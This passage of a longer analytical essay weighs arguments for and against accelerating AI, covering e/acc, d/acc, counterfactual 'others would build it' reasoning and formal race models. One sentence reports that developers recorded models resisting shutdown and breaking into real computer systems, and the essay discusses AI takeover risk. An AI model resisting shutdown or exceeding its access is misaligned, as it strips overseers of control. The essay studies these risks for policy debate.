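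Even if the physics and biology were right, facts alone cannot establish what people ought to do, as David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century. The argument also needs a premise about what is good, and the tendencies of nature are a poor guide to that. A reader of the e/acc notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the will of the universe is to recycle her nutrients. Similarly, a wildfire disperses energy much faster than the forest it destroys, but that does not make the fire good. Accelerationists' efforts are unnecessary if nobody can resist the will of the universe, and if people can resist it, they still need a reason to go along with it.

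The argument would be stronger with the further premise that societies which stop adapting lose to those that don't, so anyone who wants civilization to last should keep developing technology. There is a lot of truth in this, but evolution doesn't guarantee that existing competitors survive, and more than 99% of the species that ever lived are extinct. If machines became better than people at gaining resources, selection would favour the machines, which is what opponents of e/acc fear.

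The other premise is that more intelligence and consciousness is good, whoever or whatever has it. Jezos and bayeslord profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and expect future people to see attachment to the human form the way we see the belief that the sun goes round the earth. On this view, conscious machines could replace humanity without any great loss. Jezos and bayeslord dismiss the worry that the machines might not be conscious, arguing that unconscious ones would be outcompeted. They give no evidence for this, and chess programs already beat every human player with no sign of being conscious.

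Someone who accepts the second premise still has a reason to go slowly, because Bostrom's 2003 argument for putting safety before speed also counted the minds that the universe could hold. Someone who thinks humanity itself matters has an additional reason. Andreessen seems to hold this view, since he promises that people will always be "the masters of technology". Yet he lists Beff Jezos first among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, and Jezos makes no such promise.

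### Markets against central control

Accelerationists have a better argument from economics, which Andreessen takes from Friedrich Hayek. Hayek held that no planner can run an economy well because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. Prices bring this knowledge together. A baker who sees the price of wheat rise will use less wheat without having to know that a harvest failed on the other side of the world.

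The same may be true of AI. Nobody knows in advance which uses will be valuable or which safeguards will work. If many companies try different methods, customers can abandon the failures and rivals can copy the successes. Jezos and bayeslord add that regulators rely on very simple models of a complicated society, and that corruption at the top of a hierarchy affects everything below it. If governments allowed only one developer, everyone would suffer from its mistakes.

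Accelerationists also argue that an authority strong enough to control all advanced AI could turn it against its own citizens. Past dictators needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refused to carry out orders, but a dictator with obedient machines would not need them.

Andreessen goes further and calls innovation "inherently philanthropic". He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create, and the rest goes to everyone else. The estimate is an average for the American economy in the second half of the twentieth century, when most new products had no chance of causing a global catastrophe. It is good evidence that successful inventions benefit the public, but it doesn't show that a particular invention is safe.

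Prices reflect only the costs that somebody has to pay. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion causes a disaster that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, a little less than the figure American regulators use, the damage is $10 trillion. The company could pay at most a tenth of that before going bankrupt, so the market gives it too little reason to prevent the disaster. If the disaster killed everyone, there would be nobody left to compensate and no competitor left to learn from the mistake.

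Hayek accepted this kind of exception. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he wrote that banning certain poisons or requiring precautions in their use is compatible with competition, and that the price system fails when harm such as factory smoke spreads beyond the owner's property. His argument therefore gives strong reason to oppose a government deciding which AI products people need, but little reason to oppose it requiring every developer to test its models for dangerous capabilities.

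Competition also spreads power only while several companies can compete. Training a frontier model costs so much that few companies can afford it, and recursive self-improvement might give one of them a lead that nobody could overcome. An unregulated market could then produce the tyranny that accelerationists fear from governments. Some accelerationists answer that developers should publish their models' weights. This would weaken the leading companies, but it would also give everyone access to any dangerous abilities the models have, and a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Still, accelerationists are right that anyone proposing strict control of AI should explain who would restrain the regulators.

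### Whether the danger is too speculative

In his manifesto, Andreessen describes "existential risk" as one of the names for a "demoralization campaign" against technology. He also wants to abolish the precautionary principle, which in its strictest form forbids a new technology until someone shows it is safe. He denounces more than he argues on this point, but there is a serious case for his position.

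Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe of the kind people fear. Predictions of one depend on many uncertain steps, and a figure such as Amodei's 10% to 25% is an opinion, whereas insurers can calculate the risk of a car crash from past crashes. If an imagined disaster were enough reason to stop a technology, people could justify stopping any technology.

Excessive caution can also kill. Andreessen's example is nuclear power. The economists Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated that Germany's decision to close its reactors led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, because the coal and other fossil-fuel plants that replaced them polluted the air. Andreessen is right that people who feared nuclear power ignored a larger danger, but he exaggerates when he says that its opponents invented the precautionary principle, which historians usually trace to West German policy on clean air.

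This is a good argument against the strictest form of the principle, which would forbid almost everything. It is much weaker against people who compare risks. A homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire, and a small chance of extinction can likewise justify some delay. Also, by the time Germany closed its nuclear reactors, the world had decades of data on how many people nuclear accidents and coal smoke kill. There is no such data for superintelligence, and the first bad accident might cause extinction.

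The benefits Andreessen predicts are also speculative. He expects an "intelligence takeoff" that will raise human abilities to "unimagined heights", so he cannot dismiss the danger merely because it has no precedent. A system that could invent cures for most diseases could probably also create new diseases.

One can consistently doubt both the promises and the dangers of AI, as Belsunces Gonçalves does. He argues that nobody can check companies' claims about human-level AI, because they concern an indefinite future, and that this uncertainty helps the companies attract investment. This doubt was more reasonable a few years ago. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) notes in *Contra Scott on SURA* that AI has gone from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. An AI takeover is still conjecture, but developers have recorded models resisting shutdown and breaking into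 real computer systems.

A more practical objection is that restraint might not make anyone safer. The essay *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* argues that people who want to slow AI "cannot articulate any mechanism" by which slower development would lead to more care or better decisions. That is a fair challenge, and a call for a pause with no plan for using the time doesn't answer it. But Amodei and Bostrom have both proposed a mechanism, in which researchers learn from the capable models they already have before anyone releases more dangerous ones.

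### Defensive accelerationism

In 2023 Buterin proposed defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, in an attempt to keep what is right in accelerationism without its indifference to danger. The "d" also stands for decentralized, democratic and differential. He wants to speed up technologies that are more useful for protection than for attack, and that don't require everyone to trust a central authority.

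In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) illustrates defensive acceleration with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Sewage monitoring has already stopped two earlier outbreaks. When a new virus appears, people update their pocket air testers to detect it, and any modern hospital can soon make a vaccine from published instructions. Filters remove much of the virus from indoor air. About 60% of people wear masks when their testers detect the virus and stay at home if they are infected. Each patient then infects fewer than one other person on average, so the disease dies out without lockdowns or compulsory vaccination. The equivalent in computing would be software so hard to break into that even a very capable AI couldn't do much damage.

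Buterin agrees with accelerationists that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does harm. He also thinks restraint is unstable, because whoever cheats gets ahead, and that central control is often dangerous in itself. But he agrees with their critics that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity or take away its control over its future, and that the profit motive won't automatically favour the safest technologies. He wants a world that stays safe without "the good guys (or good AIs)" being in charge.

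Buterin found the criticism from people working on AI safety most convincing. They argue that better vaccines and safer software might take decades, while superintelligence could be only a few years away, so the dangerous technologies must slow down as well as the good ones speeding up. In reply, Buterin first suggests making people legally liable for the harm that AI does. He would start with users, who decide what to do with it, but would include companies that develop or run the models because they can better afford to pay. He would also consider holding the owners of hijacked equipment liable, to give everyone a reason to secure their computers. This seems hard on a hospital whose equipment has just been hijacked.

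If liability proved insufficient, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. He thinks one year of emergency effort could achieve as much as a century of complacent work. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that needed weekly approval from each of three international bodies to keep working, and at least one of those bodies would be independent of any military. The same approvals would apply to every machine, so the bodies could not switch off one country's computers and leave another's running.

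This plan fits awkwardly with decentralization, since it would let a few institutions switch off most of the world's AI. Buterin limits the danger by exempting consumer devices and making it impossible to favour particular users. But governments would still have to agree on the three bodies, and on what to do if one of them abused its power.

Another weakness is that defensive technology has to compete with other technologies. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* objects that the idea depends on its followers building only approved technologies and passing on that habit for generations, even though incentives often shape culture. The incentives to build defensive technology are poor. A company can charge for a drug, but it can't easily charge everyone who avoids an infection thanks to a building's clean air. Governments or charities would probably have to pay for much of the work.

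It is also hard to say whether a frontier model is defensive. A model that can find security flaws for a network's defenders can also find them for attackers. A developer can give defenders access first, which helps them repair their systems in time, but it still has to build the model. Defensive accelerationism is therefore a good reason to prefer some uses of AI to others, but a weaker reason to train the most capable general-purpose models.

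### Accelerationists in late 2026

By late 2026, accelerationists were arguing with people inside the AI industry as well as outside critics. In September, Amodei proposed pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. Under his plan, AI companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to bring authoritarian ones into the agreement (Cheng, 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*).

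The agreement between companies is the part most at odds with accelerationist principles. Andreessen counts cartels and regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to their own advantage, among the enemies of progress. Leading companies that agreed to limit their progress would look much like a cartel, whatever their motives. A common speed limit would also reduce the variety that Jezos and bayeslord think societies need to adapt. These are reasons to let someone other than the leading companies set the limit and to make sure it doesn't simply protect them from newcomers, but they don't show that a limit is unnecessary.

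Buterin has moved towards supporting a slowdown. *Crypto Bubble Check* (Francis, 2026) reported in November that he supported slowing the race to build AI data centres. Later that month he criticized a plan favoured by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which safety-minded companies build powerful AI before anyone else and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin considers this functionally the same as the nationalist argument for racing, since both assume that "we are the good guys" and should therefore accelerate. *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he also fears several companies following the plan would see one another as threats. He would prefer to divide a model's weights between countries so that no single organization had a complete copy.

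Distrust of people who present themselves as the good guys has also led to an unusual alliance between accelerationists and a supporter of pausing AI. In November 2026, Verdon and the programmer George Hotz, who has long argued that everyone should have access to powerful AI, signed a statement calling Anthropic unsafe and accusing it of trying to amass power. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute organized the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, also signed.

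Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety organized the statement, told reporters that the signatories "disagree on almost everything" but see the danger of a company that mistakes its own dominance for the greater good. Accelerationists object mainly to the dominance. They have no objection in principle to building powerful AI quickly, but they don't want one company to control it and decide what everyone else may do. People who want development to stop object to anyone building superintelligence, including a company with no wish to dominate. If Anthropic published the weights of all its models, it would resolve much of the accelerationists' complaint but give the other camp more to object to.

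## Whether another company would build it anyway

A company accused of building something dangerous can reply that if it stopped, somebody else would build the same thing. Altman made this argument to Musk in May 2015, before OpenAI existed. He wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Anthropic also bases its bet on the belief that powerful AI is coming regardless.

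This is a counterfactual argument, meaning that it judges an act by what would have happened without it, including what others would have done. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. If this company doesn't build frontier AI, another will.
2. The company's refusal would therefore prevent no harm.
3. An act that makes no difference to a harm isn't wrong because of that harm.
4. The company therefore does nothing wrong by building frontier AI.

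The first two steps are claims about the AI industry and the third is a moral principle. People dispute all three.

### Glover's weapons scientist

The classic discussion is the philosopher Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). Glover imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he turns it down. Most people wouldn't accept this excuse from a hired killer, yet Glover thought anyone who judges acts by their consequences would find it very hard to refute.

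Glover first addresses the weaker excuse that one person's act makes only a tiny difference. Suppose 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people are each eating a bowl of 100 beans, and each bandit steals one bowl. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. This time no bandit noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. Similarly, if ten companies together brought a dangerous technology forward by five years, each would be responsible for about six months of the speedup, even if nobody could detect any one company's contribution.

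The scientist's excuse is harder to answer, because if he refused the job, his replacement would do the same harm. Asking what would happen if everyone acted as he does doesn't help. An accurate description of his act is "taking a job that someone equally qualified would otherwise take", and if everyone in that position took the job, the same weapons would get built.

Glover thinks it is better to look for side effects. The scientist could do something useful instead, which his replacement might not have done. Refusing on principle would make weapons research a little less respectable and would let him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Small effects can also grow, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. But if the side effects don't outweigh the benefits of taking the job, Glover accepts the excuse.

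Side effects matter much more for a frontier developer than for one scientist. Glover remarks that a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could make an enormous difference, while most people attract no such attention. A leading AI company is more like Russell, since its rivals, investors and governments all watch what it does. Politicians who defend selling weapons to oppressive governments make a similar mistake about consequences. Christensen argues in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* that their excuse often fails because the sales do leave the victims worse off.

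### Responsibility without making a difference

Many people would reject the third step even if the first two were true. Suppose two assassins shoot the same person at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. Neither assassin made a difference to whether the victim died. If responsibility required making a difference, nobody would be responsible for the murder, which is absurd. A thief also can't defend himself by proving that another thief was waiting behind him, because he still violated the victim's right not to be stolen from.

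Glover takes a principle from the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. He objects that a person who follows this principle can avoid doing wrong himself while other people suffer as a result. He uses an example from Bernard Williams, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but offer to free nineteen if a passing traveller shoots one. Glover thinks a traveller who refused in order to preserve his integrity would care too much about his own virtue.

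A company that claims to make AI safer by joining the race resembles the traveller who agrees to shoot one person so that nineteen others will live. But the traveller knows that they will live, while the company is guessing that its participation will help, and it also earns money by taking part. A company that says only that its conduct makes no difference has an even weaker case, because it has no saved lives to weigh against its part in the danger. To use Glover's reply, a company needs evidence that its presence lowers the risk.

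### When joining the race lowers the risk

A simple inequality shows what such evidence would have to establish. A company's entry lowers the total risk of catastrophe if

*w*(*r*ₒ − *r*_f) + *m* > *s*

where:

- *w* is the chance that the company builds the decisive system, meaning the one whose safety determines whether there is a catastrophe;
- *r*ₒ is the risk of catastrophe if others build that system;
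- *r*_f is the risk if the company builds it;
- *m* is the risk that the company removes by influencing its rivals, for example by persuading them to adopt better safeguards;
- *s* is the risk that the company adds by speeding up the race.

Suppose *w* is 0.3, *r*ₒ is 20% and *r*_f is 15%. Without the company, the risk is 20%. With it, the risk is 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 20% = 18.5%, before counting its effects on rivals and on speed. The first term of the inequality is therefore 1.5 percentage points. This is less than the five-point difference between the company's risk and its rivals' because the company has only a 30% chance of building the decisive system.

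Small changes to these invented figures reverse the result. The table is in percentage points.

| Case | *w*(*r*ₒ − *r*_f) | *m* | *s* | Effect on total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Falls by 0.5 |
| Company less safe than it thinks (*r*_f = 18%) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Rises by 0.4 |
| Company less likely to win (*w* = 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Rises by 0.5 |
| Company speeds up the race more | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Rises by 0.5 |

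Nobody knows any of these quantities to within a percentage point, so nobody can be confident of the sign of the answer. People disagree about whether *r*_f is lower than *r*ₒ and, separately, about how large *m* is. The last term depends on how much time the company takes away from safety research. If an extra year of research would cut the risk by two percentage points, an entrant that brought the decisive system forward by nine months would add 1.5 points and cancel its advantage in the example. If Amodei is right about how much an extra year or two would help, a small acceleration would be enough to make a careful entrant harmful.

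The inequality also assumes that only one system matters. If every developer's system could cause a catastrophe by itself, a careful new developer would add a danger without removing any. For example, three developers that each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe would together pose a 14.3% risk. A fourth with a risk of only 2% would raise the total to 16%, unless it also made the other three safer or took their place.

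### Models of the race

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled how competition could lead developers to neglect safety. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's level of precautions is the chance that its AI is safe, so a winner at 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

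A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Here, *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, as long as the win is safe, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Each team then weighs a better chance of winning against a greater risk that its victory will be a disaster. If none of the *n* teams knows any team's skill, including its own, they all settle on a safety level of μ/(*en*), or on complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity (*e*) make them less careful. A higher μ makes them more careful, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

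The following risks of disaster come from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ set to 1, which makes abandoning all precautions worth as much as the largest possible advantage in skill.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
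| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Information is dangerous in the model because a team that knows it is behind has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut corners to stay ahead. More teams usually increase the risk too, but they can lower it if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. The unskilled teams then take most of the risks, and an unskilled team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

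The more strongly a developer believes that a rival's victory would be terrible, the more safety it should rationally give up to prevent it. This effect of enmity is awkward for companies founded partly out of distrust of a rival, as OpenAI and Anthropic were.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies how fast laboratories develop AI rather than what precautions they take. Each laboratory in the model uses a fixed 5% of its computing power for safety and divides the rest between serving customers and research on more capable AI. The race starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Laboratories that finish earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them ruins them all.

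A laboratory that slows down by itself gives up the full benefit of arriving early, while its own slower progress removes only part of the industry's danger. With *N* laboratories, each accepts another month's delay only if slowing the whole industry by a month would reduce the accumulated danger by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *r* is how much value a month's delay costs, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's figures for three laboratories, this comes to 8.3%. A rule binding all of them would accept the delay for a reduction of just 0.25%, because nobody would lose ground to a rival.

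In Gan's model, three racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. The 75% is an assumption, which Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the risk from racing is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%.

The number of competitors also matters a great deal. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. The third entrant adds 22 percentage points, far more than the 1.5 points the careful company gained in the earlier example. The comparison is rough, since the laboratories in the model are all equally careful and the size of the effect depends on assumptions about the prize. But it shows how the added risk from a faster race could outweigh a small advantage in safety.

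Openness has different effects in the two models. In the 2013 model, teams compete harder when they learn how far along their rivals are. In Gan's model, if all laboratories publish their discoveries immediately, none can get ahead, so they slow to the pace of the common rule. Real companies don't publish everything immediately, and Gan's model doesn't include foreign rivals who would read the results.

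By Gan's figures, even one company's restraint can reduce the risk. If one of three laboratories slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut their research from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is a large drop, though only 27% of the improvement from a common rule. With a smaller prize, rivals might respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

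There is some evidence that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of human participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. They chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, and when they were falling behind. These results come from exploratory analyses of a game, so they only suggest how companies might behave. Countries may behave similarly. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They reply that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, so a country can't treat the opponent's choice as fixed.

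### Whether new companies sped up the field

OpenAI's founding probably made powerful AI arrive sooner. Its donors pledged $1 billion in 2015, although it later reported receiving only about $130 million. In 2017, Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, but OpenAI did more than anyone else to show how much such models improve as they get bigger. GPT-3, which it announced in 2020, was ten times the size of any earlier model of its kind.

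Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that choices like these brought general intelligence decades closer, and points out that experts' forecasts have become much shorter since 2020. The shorter forecasts aren't strong evidence about OpenAI's effect, because forecasts also shorten when people discover that a problem is easier than they thought. Google was building larger language models too, and would probably have reached similar results later, though it is hard to say how much later.

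The response to ChatGPT is better evidence. Google had announced a similar chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but had kept it from the general public, partly out of caution. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks the *New York Times* reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". Google announced its own public chatbot in February 2023 and merged its two main AI laboratories in April. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, said of Google in an interview with *The Verge* that he wanted people to know "we made them dance".

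In this case a company that already had the technology changed its plans because a competitor acted first. Releases sped up and spending rose, and the added spending paid for larger models. The events don't show how much sooner those models arrived, and OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before it released ChatGPT.

Anthropic's history gives some support to both sides. It trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, explaining in March 2023 that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. This did not prevent a race, since ChatGPT came out a few months after Anthropic could have released something similar. The gap suggests that one company holding back a product might delay a race by about half a year.

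Anthropic then changed course and released Claude in March 2023. A year later, it said that its newest model beat rival models on most of the common tests. It also led in some products, such as Claude Code, a program released in February 2025 that writes and runs software with little supervision. OpenAI released a similar tool in April, and Google did in June. Such tools matter more than most products because they also speed up AI research. OpenAI and Google may already have been working on theirs, so the dates alone can't prove that Anthropic hurried them.

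Given this evidence, *s* is unlikely to be zero for any successful entrant. OpenAI plausibly moved the field forward by more than the nine months that would cancel the benefit in the earlier example. Anthropic's effect is less clear, because OpenAI and Google were already racing when it entered. For the same reason, a small laboratory that copies existing methods probably speeds up the race less than a company that tries to lead it.

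### Whether technology's course is fixed

Some people think all this matters little because technology follows its own course. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. Barriers can delay the water but can't stop it from reaching the bottom. The three founded Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate all work. Fortune reported that the head of the campaign group PauseAI US called Besiroglu a traitor for starting the company, because he had earlier cofounded a nonprofit that studies AI's progress and effects.

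Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found the process that industry still uses to make aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues also note that the Aztecs and the Spanish developed irrigation, currency and bureaucracy without contact. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it only two years later.

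They address the obvious counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. Countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but many built nuclear weapons, which have no substitute. Nobody has cloned a person, but cloning would take decades to give any country an advantage. They conclude that attempts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, as they expect AI to do.

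Drago replies that societies often don't use technologies within their reach, as when the Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts. He also says the theory is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always say that an unused technology wasn't useful enough or will be used later. Kulveit objects in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that the theory leaves out the possibility that humanity will become better at coordinating.

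Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that a single inventor is replaceable, but weaker evidence about frontier AI, because Hall made aluminium in a woodshed while a frontier model costs billions of dollars. A 2020 survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) found 72 projects to build artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Many people would therefore try, but few of those projects could afford the computing power, and a small number of governments and companies control most of the supply of advanced chips.

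The moral argument needs a stronger claim than the one Barnett and colleagues defend, because they accept that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology. If a delay gives researchers time to make AI safer, a company can do serious harm by hastening something inevitable, just as a murderer does by killing someone who would eventually have died anyway. The Mechanize essay ends by inviting engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", which makes sense only if their choices affect when it happens.

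### Whether a leading company should shut down

Some critics draw the opposite conclusion from the effects companies have on one another. They think a leading developer should shut down and announce that it did so because its technology could kill everyone and nobody knows how to make it safe. In a milder version of the proposal, the company would stop building stronger models and spend its remaining money on safety research and on getting governments to cooperate.

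The proposal relies on the signal a company would send by closing. When an AI company warns about extinction, cynics can say it is advertising how powerful its products are, but they could not say that of a company that gave up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Politicians might take the danger more seriously, and employees elsewhere might ask why their own company was continuing. Closing would also weaken every other developer's claim that nobody will ever stop.

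The main objection is that competitors would take over the company's customers, staff and rented computers. Something like this nearly happened to OpenAI in November 2023, after its board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. More than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them all, and Altman was back within five days. The board wasn't trying to end AI development, but the episode shows how quickly a company's staff could resume the same work elsewhere. Gan's figure of 57% doesn't apply to such a shutdown, because in the model the restrained laboratory keeps its rivals from getting its computing power.

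A company that closed for ethical reasons would also lose its influence and its ability to study its own newest models. The public might not believe its explanation. If it had huge spending commitments and closed suddenly, people could suspect that the business was failing and that ethics was an excuse.

The history of biological weapons shows that unilateral restraint can make an agreement possible, but doesn't remove the need to check that others comply. In 1969 the United States renounced these weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, which helped bring about the 1972 international treaty banning them. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme.

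Deciding whether to leave the race is also different from deciding whether to enter it. If a company has already taught its rivals how to build better models, they will keep that knowledge after it closes. It might therefore have been wrong to start the company but still be right to keep it open. The reverse is also possible, if the company was once useful but now mainly drives the race. The case for closing depends on how much it would affect the company's rivals, and is strongest when they copy its methods.

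### What would count as evidence

If others would build AI anyway, we should expect rivals to make the same advances at about the same time without copying one another. The gap between the leading developer and the next one is a misleading measure of whether they would. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through problems at length before answering, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model four months later. That gap shows how fast a company can follow once another has demonstrated that a method works, but not how long DeepSeek would have taken if OpenAI had never tried.

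Internal documents would be more informative. ChatGPT changed little if Google's budgets and release plans from before November 2022 already included what it did the following year, and a lot if Google rewrote them in December. Developers could show outside researchers such records for their own major decisions, including what they knew about competitors' plans at the time.

The shutdown proposal is harder to test, since no leading developer has closed for this reason. One company could try a smaller experiment by postponing a major training run for three months, publishing its reasons, and not letting competitors use the idle computers. If rivals also slowed down, or governments began negotiating limits, that would be evidence that the signal works. If rivals hired its researchers and kept to their schedules, that would support the view that restraint by one company achieves little. A developer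 that relies on the counterfactual argument should also say in advance which results would change its mind. Otherwise it could treat all progress by rivals, including progress it caused, as proof that the race is inevitable.

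## Whether safer or more democratic developers should lead

If somebody is going to build powerful AI, it matters who builds it first. Frontier developers conclude from this that a careful company should stay ahead of careless ones, and that democracies should reach powerful AI before authoritarian states. A person can accept either conclusion without the other. For example, someone who fears China might not mind which American company wins.

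The argument that a safer company should lead holds only if the company is safer than its rivals in ways that affect the chance of catastrophe. It must also get ahead and use its lead for safety, and the good this does must outweigh the harm of speeding up the race. The argument that democracies should lead requires that an authoritarian government would use powerful AI in much worse ways than a democratic one, that faster development would keep democracies ahead, and that no agreement could make the race unnecessary.

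Even if a developer is safer or more democratic than its competitors, that doesn't make building AI acceptable. A surgeon who loses 10% of patients is better than one who loses 20%, but a healthy person should refuse an operation from either. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) asks whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone because you would do it more safely than the competition. He isn't confident of the answer, but he thinks anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

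### Whether one company is safer than another

Two nonprofits published safety ratings of AI companies in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute asked a panel of experts to grade seven developers. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. Meta and xAI got Ds, and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and DeepSeek failed. No company got more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. SaferAI, a French organization, scored companies' risk management and gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%.

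Both ratings put Anthropic narrowly ahead of OpenAI, but only one rated Google DeepMind safer than Meta. By December 2025, OpenAI had also reached a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's index. Both ratings relied heavily on what companies publish, so a company could improve its score by writing better documents. Nobody knows how to convert a grade into a probability of catastrophe. In the earlier example of a careful company joining the race, an error of three percentage points about its own risk was enough to turn a benefit into a harm, and no existing rating is nearly that precise.

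Testing the models gives more direct evidence. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 model behaved as well as its own models or better, but that two other OpenAI models were more likely to help with misuse. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, by the pseudonymous CA23 (2026), judges Anthropic's models to be "obviously" less misaligned than OpenAI's in everyday, observable ways. Even if that is true, it may be weak evidence of how a superintelligence from either company would behave.

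When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it described the model as both its best aligned so far and its greatest alignment-related risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reproduces the company's explanation that a skilled mountain guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire the skilled guide for harder climbs. Similarly, a careful company at the frontier could pose a greater risk than a careless one whose models are too weak to do much harm.

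A third kind of evidence is whether a company has kept its word. *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?* describes a charge that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. The company later released models that it said advanced the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. Impressions are hard to prove, but if the charge is true, it weakens any plan that relies on the company's restraint.

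The ratings can distinguish companies that have serious safety policies from those that don't, but they can't show that the top-rated company is safer than the second by enough to justify racing. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access to an AI company, could make better comparisons if every leading developer admitted them and let them publish results in a common form.

Even the best company might do too little to address the danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that one can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". Max Tegmark seems to take a similar view, since he heads the institute that ranked Anthropic first and he later signed the statement calling it unsafe.

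### Gaining a lead and spending it

A safer company reduces the risk only if it does something useful with its position. The best-known proposal is to get ahead and then "burn the lead" by halting just short of superintelligence and working on alignment until rivals have almost caught up.

Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, defends this as a backup. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", which for a company means the shutdown discussed earlier. Alexander would prefer a global pause lasting decades, which he calls Plan A. If that fails, his Plan C has four steps:

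1. Companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead of the others as they can.
2. On the brink of superintelligence, they agree to pause together.
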